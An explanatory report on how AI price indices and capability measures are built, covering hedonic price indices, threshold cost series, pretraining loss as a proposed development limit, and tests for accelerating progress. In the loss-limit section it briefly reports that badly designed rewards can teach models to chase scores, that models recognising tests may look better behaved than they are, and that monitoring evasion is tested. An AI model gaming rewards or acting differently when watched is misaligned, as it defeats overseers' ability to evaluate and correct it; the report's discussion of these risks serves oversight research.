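The hedonic figure comes from regressing log price on capability and month. C's arrival lowers the average log price by 0.23 and raises average capability by 0.17. In the regression, each extra unit of capability is associated with an increase of 0.99 in log price. The price at constant capability therefore falls by 0.23 + 0.17 × 0.99, or about 0.40 in logs, which is 33%. The fall is smaller than 75% because B is still on sale at $4, and an unweighted regression gives B the same weight as C even if everyone has stopped buying B.

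### Joining prices to capability

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds matched-model and hedonic price indices for text and code models. The data contain 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, covering February 2024 to August 2026. Most come from archived web pages, whose code often contains prices missing from the visible text. Each price is for a million tokens, with three input tokens for every output token.

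Zhu measured quality with 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate. They account for 701 listings, each of which is one model offered by one provider. Zhu's statistical model, which is close to that of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark.

Unlike Epoch AI, Zhu estimated the scale in two stages. The first stage used only ten "anchor" benchmarks, each with at least ten scores on either side of July 1, 2024 and enough variation to separate recent models. The second stage held the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This method prevents new benchmarks with few scores from distorting the link between old and new models, but any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale.

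The hedonic index comes from the regression

log p = α + βθ + δ_t + error

where p is a listing's price in month t, θ is the model's capability, β is the slope of log price against capability, and δ_t is a separate number for each month. The change in δ_t from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Unlike in the time-product-dummy regression, a new model can affect the index in its first month on sale.

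Zhu ran the regression on a moving 13-month window, because a single regression for the whole period would assume that the market's price for capability never changed. Zhu then joined the results with a movement splice, which takes only each window's latest monthly change. In the version that treats capability estimates as exact, β fell from 1.24 to 0.63, so a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much at the start and 1.9 times as much at the end.

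Each month's change in the index has two parts:

δ_t − δ_(t−1) = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

The price term is the change in the average listing's price, and the quality term is the change in its capability, valued at the current market rate.

### A fall that came in steps

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model indices fell by 7% a year (0.07 in natural logarithms). The hedonic index fell by 40% a year (0.51 in logs, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89). The average log list price rose by 0.07 a year, but the average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months. In the regression, that gain was equivalent to a fall in log price of 0.58 a year, so the hedonic index's whole decline came from better models.

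Three months account for more than 60% of it:

| Month | Change in log index | Share of total fall | Entrants with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | 20% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | 29% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

Half of the fall came in February and September. In all three months, listings already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002. A matched-model index follows only those listings, so it barely changed. When it added the new models a month later, it recorded only their price changes after launch, not how much better they were than older models at similar prices.

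Eight of the fifteen models that entered the data in February 2025 were older models missing from the earlier archived pages. Leaving out the seven new releases removes only 57% of that month's fall, whereas the same exclusion removes all of September's fall. Part of February's fall may therefore reflect better coverage of the market.

Zhu cites a similar finding for microprocessors. Chipmakers stopped cutting the list prices of existing chips, so the official matched-model index understated how fast prices were falling. The same error could affect AI statistics, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, to measure software prices in the consumer price index. If spending on AI services doubled in a year, real purchases would appear to have grown about 2.1-fold using the matched-model index and 3.3-fold using the hedonic index.

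The yearly rates depend on the dates chosen. The hedonic index fell by 0.81 from January to December 2025, then rose by a statistically insignificant 0.05 by July 2026. Starting a month later, which excludes the February drop, lowers the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.43. A single regression for February 2024 to July 2026 gives a yearly fall of 0.26, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 0.15 for matched models. The sevenfold gap between the two methods is therefore specific to a period when a few cheap, capable models arrived.

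Choosing the end date also required judgment. An earlier version of the paper included August 2026 and reported a yearly fall of 0.73. August was the only month with prices from live websites instead of archived pages. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the 203 models with prices in both months had a median price change of zero, so much of the index's fall that month reflected the new source. Zhu dropped August after seeing this, overriding a rule written before the inspection. Changing a rule after seeing the results usually deserves suspicion, but this change had a good reason and made the headline result smaller.

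### Uncertain capability scores

A computer's memory is a known quantity, but a language model's capability is an estimate. The median standard error on Zhu's scale is 0.135, but some rarely tested models have errors above 1. Zhu compared three ways of handling this:

- **Plausible values.** Zhu drew 20 possible capabilities for each model from its range of uncertainty, calculated the index with each set and combined the results. This was the method chosen in advance. The draws ignore prices, so they weaken the estimated link between price and capability, to about 0.61 of its strength without them.
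- **Regression calibration.** This moves each estimate toward the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and moves the least certain estimates furthest.
- **Point estimates.** These treat every capability estimate as exact.

The yearly fall is 0.51 with plausible values, 0.75 with regression calibration and 0.89 with point estimates. Zhu doesn't know which is right. Plausible values have a known bias toward a slow decline, but this doesn't make either alternative correct. Random errors in a measure of quality normally flatten its estimated relationship with price, so correcting for them should raise β. But regression calibration lowers the median β from 1.00 to 0.82, so the errors may not be the simple random kind the method assumes.

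### Six suspect benchmarks

Before estimating the index, Zhu registered a plan to audit the capability scale. The main concern was contamination, which occurs when benchmark questions or answers get into a model's training data. Contamination makes the affected models look more capable than they are.

The main test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. It could not assess seven of the ten anchors, because nearly all the models in the data were released after them. A second test checked whether models from some years did better or worse on a benchmark than their overall capability predicted, after allowing for the compression of scores near 100%.

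The second test flagged six of the nine anchors that had enough data: the general knowledge test MMLU, the school math problems of GSM8K, the science questions of GPQA Diamond and AI2's ARC, and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. This pattern fits contamination but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways. Newer ones, for example, have had more training in mathematics.

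Zhu then re-estimated the scale without the six. The new ranking of models was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998, but the index fell much more slowly.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall, all ten anchors | Yearly fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
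| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Two capability scales can rank models in the same order and still give different price indices. Suppose both scales rate model X at 0 and model Y at 1. X costs $1 and Y costs $2, so assume that the price doubles with each unit of capability. A new model, Z, costs $2 and ranks above both on either scale. If the first scale rates Z at 2, it would have cost $4 at the old prices, so the price of capability has fallen by half. If the second rates Z at only 1.2, it would have cost $2.30, and the fall is 13%.

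A hedonic index thus uses the distances between capability scores as well as their order. In Zhu's data, removing the six anchors hardly changed the average model's improvement, which went from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations with point estimates. But it lowered the median β from 1.00 to 0.48, so the same improvement was worth about half as much in log price. The same concern applies to any calculation that uses gaps in the ECI, since similar rankings on two capability scales are weak evidence that the sizes of improvements are also similar.

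The plausible-values method had already flattened the slope, so its change from 0.51 to 0.34 is too uncertain to establish a real difference. With the other two methods, the drop is well outside the range of sampling error. That doesn't confirm the contamination, because the index would also change if the six benchmarks were sound but measured something different from the other four.

The remaining anchors may not be clean either. According to the paper's appendix, the main test flagged all three anchors it could assess (WeirdML, OTIS Mock AIME and METR's time horizons), yet all three stayed in the reduced set. The only anchor that neither test flagged was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The lower rates therefore show how sensitive the index is to its anchors, but they are not necessarily better estimates.

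The rest of the audit gave mixed results:

- The data were too sparse to determine whether capability has one dimension or several.
- The scale agreed well with outside measures, including a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI. Zhu gives this little weight because almost any competent measure would pass.
- Capabilities estimated from individual questions agreed less well with the scale. The median correlation across five benchmarks was 0.73, and it was only 0.10 for chess puzzles.
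- Zhu expected the best models to have the least certain scores because they saturate benchmarks. The opposite was true, since developers and leaderboards test those models on more benchmarks.

The central estimate of the hedonic fall is at least 4.7 times the matched-model fall in all six versions in the table. The evidence that matched-model indices miss most of the decline is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of decline.

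### Missing weights and token counts

No public spending data cover the whole period, so Zhu's indices give little-used models the same weight as popular ones. An 80% price cut on any one of the 295 listings in July 2026 would lower an unweighted Jevons index by about half a percent, however many customers that model had.

Zhu could test the effect of weighting by usage on only 56 models, using 2025 data from the marketplace OpenRouter. In a single hedonic regression for these models, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year (1.94 log points) without weights and about 21-fold (3.07 log points) with each model weighted by its share of tokens. The matched-model index for the same models rose. The intervals are wide, and OpenRouter's customers may switch models more readily than most, but the result suggests that prices fell much faster for the models these customers used than for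 the average listing.

Price per token can also mislead about the cost of a job, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many, the job costs 50% more. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. Two of the three versions of this index rose, by 0.31 and 0.79 a year, and the third fell by 0.48 a year, but every interval included zero.

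The main problem was that the firm Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months, so 66% of the observations use token counts that were measured later. Zhu withdrew a result for the price per task that an earlier version of the paper had reported. List prices are also an uncertain measure of what customers pay, because they leave out discounts for large customers, and nobody outside the companies knows whether these discounts have grown.

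### The cheapest model above a threshold

Most published estimates of falling AI prices track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, much as the AlexNet index tracks the least compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Zhu cites a 2024 estimate by Appenzeller that prices fell tenfold a year.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), an Epoch AI study, applied this method to six benchmarks. It used the scores of well-known models as thresholds and tracked the lowest price per token at which any model matched each one. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the thresholds, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, and the fastest falls came in the last year, so it was unclear whether they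 would last.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, also found that how fast prices fall depends on the level of performance. Prices fell almost 32-fold a year for high-performing models but only about 1.7-fold for the weakest, a rate close to the estimated improvement in AI's energy efficiency. Part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from running more expensive models, so the record score can become more expensive to reach even while the price of a fixed score falls quickly.

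Both studies used thresholds, but they measured the price per token, which leaves out how many tokens a model uses. *The plunging price of thought* (2026), by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, measures the cost per question instead. For each score on five benchmarks of math, science and games, it takes the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that could reach that score at each date. This cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

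Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example from GPQA Diamond in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. The score is adjusted for guessing, so 75% means answering 81.25% of the questions correctly.

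This example is much faster than the average, at roughly 80-fold a year. Costs tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score:

| Group | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Math | 50–52% | 16–19× |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10× |
| When a score is first reached | 66% | 75× |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

The first company to reach a new level may briefly be able to charge a premium before competitors force the price down. Pplware notes that the report did not test this explanation. The average rate of price decline across many thresholds depends on how old the thresholds are. A study that keeps adding new, high scores will find faster price declines than one that keeps following the same old scores.

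### Why the rates differ

| Series | Period | What it measures | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 – July 2026 | Each listing's own price per token | 1.07× |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 – July 2026 | Price per token of all listings, at constant capability | 1.7× (1.4–2.4 across six versions) |
| *The Price of Progress* | To 2025 | Price at different levels of performance | 1.7× to 32× |
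| Cottier and colleagues | April 2023 – March 2025 | Lowest price per token at a given score | 9× to 900× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | Lowest cost per question at a given score | 13× |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a broader price indicator that covers other kinds of AI as well as text models. As André, Bétin and colleagues described in 2025, it adjusts prices for quality using the characteristics of models and their providers, and weights the different kinds of AI by an assumed pattern of demand. According to Zhu, the indicator fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, equivalent to a 2.4-fold fall each year.

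Cottier and colleagues studied almost the same period, yet prices fell 9-fold a year even at their slowest threshold. Different dates therefore can't explain most of the gap between broad indices and threshold series. The OECD's wider coverage may explain part of it. A more general reason is that a broad index includes models that are no longer good value, while a threshold series drops a model as soon as a cheaper one matches it, as in the example with models B and C.

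This isn't the whole explanation either, because Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability in the same data. That price fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold for those in the top quarter. Both rates are similar to the hedonic rates and far below 13-fold. But the median was already a low threshold by the standards of January 2025, and prices tend to fall more slowly at older thresholds. Zhu's series also measures the price per token, not per question, so it leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens.

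How each series defines quality probably matters too. Zhu's capability estimate combines many benchmarks, whereas a threshold series usually relies on one at a time. When hundreds of models are compared to find the cheapest above a score, the cheapest is more likely to be one that developers trained for that test, or one that scored well by luck. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman acknowledge the risk of training for benchmarks, and that real users save less than the series implies because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

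The threshold series is most useful to a customer who can easily switch and whose work resembles the benchmark. A statistical agency needs an index that covers what people buy. A threshold series can't provide that, and Zhu's unweighted index does so only partly. None of the series measures what it costs companies to run their models, because companies may sell below cost to win customers or charge a large margin when they have no close competitor.

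How AI compares with other technologies also depends on the price series used. Emberson and Roodman compared their 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices with yearly falls of 1.84-fold for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2025, 1.51-fold for computing from 1940 to 2001, 1.16-fold for lithium-ion batteries from 1991 to 2024, and 1.05-fold for US household electricity from 1892 to 1973. According to Pplware, they caution that the older series use market prices for more uniform products. At Zhu's main hedonic rate of 1.7-fold, AI prices fell faster than computing prices but slower than DNA sequencing prices. They fell faster than both when all ten anchors and point estimates were used, and slower than both when the six flagged benchmarks were excluded.

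## Pretraining loss as a common measure

The measures of capability and price described so far rely on benchmarks, which leading models eventually saturate. Pretraining loss, or how badly a base model predicts unseen text, can provide a longer series. A base model is a language model before further training in reasoning, conversation or tool use. Leading developers usually treat these figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also proposed that AI companies use loss to set shared limits on development.

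### Log-perplexity

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model assigns them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. Their average, 1.03, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.03, or 2.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a better model doubles the probability of the hardest token to 0.2, log-perplexity falls to 0.80. Raising the easiest token's probability from 0.9 to 1 would lower log-perplexity by less than 0.04.

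OpenAI calculates log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of training. Pachocki associates several levels of log-perplexity with new abilities. The percentages below are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms, the usual convention.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
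| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 50–51% | Further abilities, which he can't predict |

The increase from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so it compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 in loss per token makes the whole passage e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as probable under the model.

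Unlike a benchmark score, loss improves when a model raises the probability of a correct token from 0.6 to 0.7, even though that token was already its first choice. Because the evaluation text stays the same, the loss series is a fixed-base index with a single item, so it needs no weights or chain of overlapping tests.

Company code suits this purpose because models can't have memorized it from the internet. Members of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called their company's code their best held-out test and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the single repository that holds all of that code. But Pachocki considers code a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on, so even this series covers only about four years.

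It is less certain whether loss explains the abilities in the table. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which ones would appear at which level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out on thezvi that loss and mathematical ability would be correlated anyway, since nearly everything about the models improves over time. Researchers can also try to predict abilities without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, fitted a power law that relates benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. The power law extrapolated better than the usual approach through loss, although only for a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters.

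### Limits based on loss

Pachocki worries most that AI will soon speed up pretraining research. OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems quite suddenly, and he thinks a similarly sudden burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. Loss would measure such advances whether people or AI systems made them.

He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would define "well enough" in advance by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He also wants common standards for evaluating models in the 0.68–0.70 range before anyone uses them.

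A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because a compute limit gets looser as algorithms improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, prefers loss for this reason but is not sure it is the right measure. A disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, supports the point about compute. He said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, an older and weaker model.

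### The break in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's series for METR. They plotted the log-perplexity of 13 models against release date and fitted a line with two straight segments, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the old rate but takes just under one at the new rate.

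The multiple of seven is imprecise because the later segment covers less than a year and because the calculation divides by a very small number. If the fall over the roughly three years before the break had been 0.02 larger, the multiple would be about 5.5, and if it had been 0.02 smaller, about 10. METR gives a range of roughly 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

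In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers a mundane explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the default explanation and criticizes METR for not including it.

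OpenAI's explanation is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. If this is right, part of the fast decline in loss is catching up, so the recent rate doesn't show how quickly loss will fall once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

### From loss to effective compute

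A fall of 0.15 has no obvious meaning on its own, so it helps to convert it into effective compute, the training compute that a fixed set of methods would need for the same result. A simple scaling law is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because some text is unpredictable in principle, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. If loss falls from L₁ to L₂, rearranging the formula gives

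C₂/C₁ = [(L₁ − E)/(L₂ − E)]^(1/α)

A cancels out, but the result still depends on the floor, E. If loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 and E is 0.4, the part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.51 to 0.36, a ratio of 1.42. With an illustrative α of 0.15, raising that ratio to the power of 1/α gives about 10. If E is 0.6 instead, the part above the floor falls from 0.31 to 0.16, a ratio of 1.94, and the result is about 82.

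| Fall in loss | Floor of 0 | Floor of 0.4 | Floor of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 1.8× | 2.6× | 4.6× |
| 0.91 to 0.76 | 3.3× | 10× | 82× |
| 0.76 to 0.69 | 1.9× | 4.2× | 46× |

Nobody knows the loss floor for OpenAI's code, so the same measurements are consistent with either a modest or a huge increase in effective compute. This uncertainty grows as loss approaches the floor. Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the main problems with using loss as a shared measure. He expects apparent progress to slow near the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence.

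The implied increase also depends on the exponent, α. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a value of 0.093 for modern transformers in their small-scale experiments. With an α of 0.10, the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 implies a 33-fold increase for the lower floor and about a 750-fold increase for the higher one.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. OpenAI's team describes a convention in *GPT 4.5* in which each whole version number stands for a 100-fold step, so half a number should mean about tenfold. Loss fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5. With an α of 0.15, this implies 1.6 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.4 and 2.2 times if it is 0.6. Either the exponent is too high for this code, GPT-4.5 fell short of its intended step, or something else in the measurement changed between the two models.

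The formula also gives weak support to gw's account, because it makes the years before 2026 look abnormally slow for a leading developer. With the same α and floors, a fall of 0.022 a year from a loss of about 0.9 implies that effective compute grew by only 34% to 63% a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, before any gain from better algorithms. In 2026, loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76 in about a year, which implies roughly 10-fold to 82-fold growth in effective compute. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold, which is within that range. The support is weak because the calculation assumes a value for the exponent and assumes that all the models follow a single curve.

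Comparing compute at equal loss avoids the problem of the floor. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, reports matching the loss of the open-weight base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations. Magic then trained a larger model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and it surpassed every publicly available open base model. No competing model matched its loss, so Magic had to return to a fitted curve to estimate that such a model would otherwise cost more than $100 million.

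### Could the break be an artifact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same tokens and an unusually hard file raises all their losses. It can still mislead if it overrepresents kinds of code that newer models were trained on more.

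A change of tokenizer could also distort the graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used its successor, o200k, and the series may not correct for the switch. Suppose the new tokens are 2.2% longer on this code. A model that predicts the text exactly as well as before then spreads the same total loss over fewer tokens, so its log-perplexity rises from 0.90 to 0.92. This would hide 0.02 of real progress before 2026. Correcting for it would reduce the ratio of the two rates from about 7 to 5.5, so a tokenizer change of this size would account for only part of the break.

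Anthropic's data make it less likely that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is purely an artifact. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to Pachocki. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That pattern also fits the view that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and was catching up.

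The two companies' curves use different test data, so their levels and slopes are not comparable. A lower loss may mean only that a developer trained on more text like the test, or that the test contains more repetitive code. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, using the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

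Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte, which is the loss divided by ln 2, to convert it to bits, and by the average number of bytes in a token. At four bytes per token, a log-perplexity of 0.91 is 0.33 bits per byte. This removes the effect of token length but not of the choice of text, so companies would also need a shared test set that none of them could train on.

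### Gains that loss doesn't record

Reasoning before answering makes models far more capable without lowering the loss of the base model, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
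| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while pretraining loss hardly changed. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

According to METR, capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a December 5 note, three of its researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this ability and base-model quality in OpenAI's models has changed over time. Techkoll points out that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

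Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but, because of these gaps, an inadequate basis for a limit. Developers who had to stop at a certain loss could put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue unintended goals. He also warns that a loss target is easy to manipulate. A developer could stay within the limit by leaving out training text that resembles the test, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

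It is also unclear whether lower loss makes a model more dangerous. Pachocki expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss falls. In Anthropic's recent tests, however, larger models had slightly lower scores for misaligned behavior, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have become better at recognizing tests, which could make them look better behaved than they are. He would rather combine capability benchmarks of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also proposes that developers wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

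## Has progress accelerated? Comparing rates of change at the frontier

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026, but capability indices show no matching break, so whether AI is improving faster than before depends on the measure. People who say that it is improving "twice as fast" have usually fitted one straight line to the index values of frontier models from before a certain date and another to those from after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The result can change with the index, the set of frontier models, the date, or the use of straight lines.

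### What the ratio depends on

Suppose an index starts at 100 and rises to 110, 120 and 140 over the next three years. The third year's gain is twice the gain in each of the first two. The table converts these four readings to other scales, all of which keep them in the same order.

| Scale | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Last gain ÷ earlier yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original index | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 2.0 |
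| Tripled, plus 50 | 350 | 380 | 410 | 470 | 2.0 |
| Logarithm | 4.61 | 4.70 | 4.79 | 4.94 | 1.7 |
| Square | 10,000 | 12,100 | 14,400 | 19,600 | 2.4 |

Changing the index's origin or unit leaves the ratio at 2, because the added constant drops out of each gain and the multiplier cancels in the division. The arbitrary origin and unit of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore don't affect the ratio. Stretching one part of the scale more than another does change it, and a strong enough stretch could make it any positive number. A claim that progress has doubled thus depends on the disputed assumption that equal gaps in the index represent equal progress.

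Measured in hours, a time horizon that doubles every seven months always accelerates, since it gains one hour, then two, then four. Analysts therefore use its logarithm, which rises in a straight line when doubling is steady. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from 2026, puts current growth at tenfold a year. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, is equivalent to 3.3-fold a year. The slope of the logarithm has therefore increased by a factor of ln 10 / ln 3.3, or 1.9. Dividing 10 by 3.3 would wrongly suggest that growth has tripled.

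Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so even a logarithmic scale may exaggerate progress across that range. Suppose raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes half as much improvement as raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models that improve steadily might then take six months for the first tenfold rise and a year for the next, and the chart would show progress slowing by half even though the rate of improvement had not changed. Progress would likewise appear to accelerate as models entered the 2-to-30-minute range. The best models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, close to where analysts look for a break in the trend.

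### Searching for a break

An ordinary statistical test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst fixes the date of the break in advance. Trying many dates and keeping the best one raises that rate, so the analyst needs a stricter test. With ten independent dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. False alarms were also common in the simulations for Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper.

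It is also very tempting to move the break to suit an explanation. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an online discussion, one participant thinks the break in the time-horizon trend could be as late as mid-2024 and favors an explanation based on a reinforcement-learning method published that year. That explanation may be right, but if it influenced the choice of date, the date is not independent evidence for it.

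Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses two safeguards. One is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a curve for every parameter it adds:

BIC = n × ln(squared error / n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of models and k is the number of parameters, and the preferred curve is the one with the lowest BIC. A break adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, so with 20 models it has to reduce the squared error by about 26% to lower the BIC.

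The main safeguard is to test each curve on models that were not used to fit it. A curve with too many parameters usually does badly in such a test because it has fitted noise. Epoch AI tested eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether leaving out single observations, or blocks of them, changed which curve ranked first.

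### Epoch AI's results

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown 90% faster since April 2024 than over the preceding two years. METR's time horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024. On a logarithmic scale, a 40% steeper slope shortens a doubling time of seven months to five.

Epoch AI linked both breaks to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The ECI break comes five months before that release, which is too early for this explanation, though a fitted break date is rarely accurate to within a few months.

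Epoch AI tested the explanation in its April 2026 report by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Across three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of math benchmarks), the separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Some smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate. It also could not separate the effect of reasoning from other changes in the same months, such as models using more computing power to answer.

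The fourth measure, based on the unusual machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, showed no acceleration; a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily go undetected. Still, the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on math and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers can train on the results. The acceleration may be much weaker in work that is harder to check.

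Epoch AI repeated the comparison with data from September 1, 2026. The ECI frontier had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of about 2.2 using unrounded rates. In September 2024 the reasoning frontier was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning one, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

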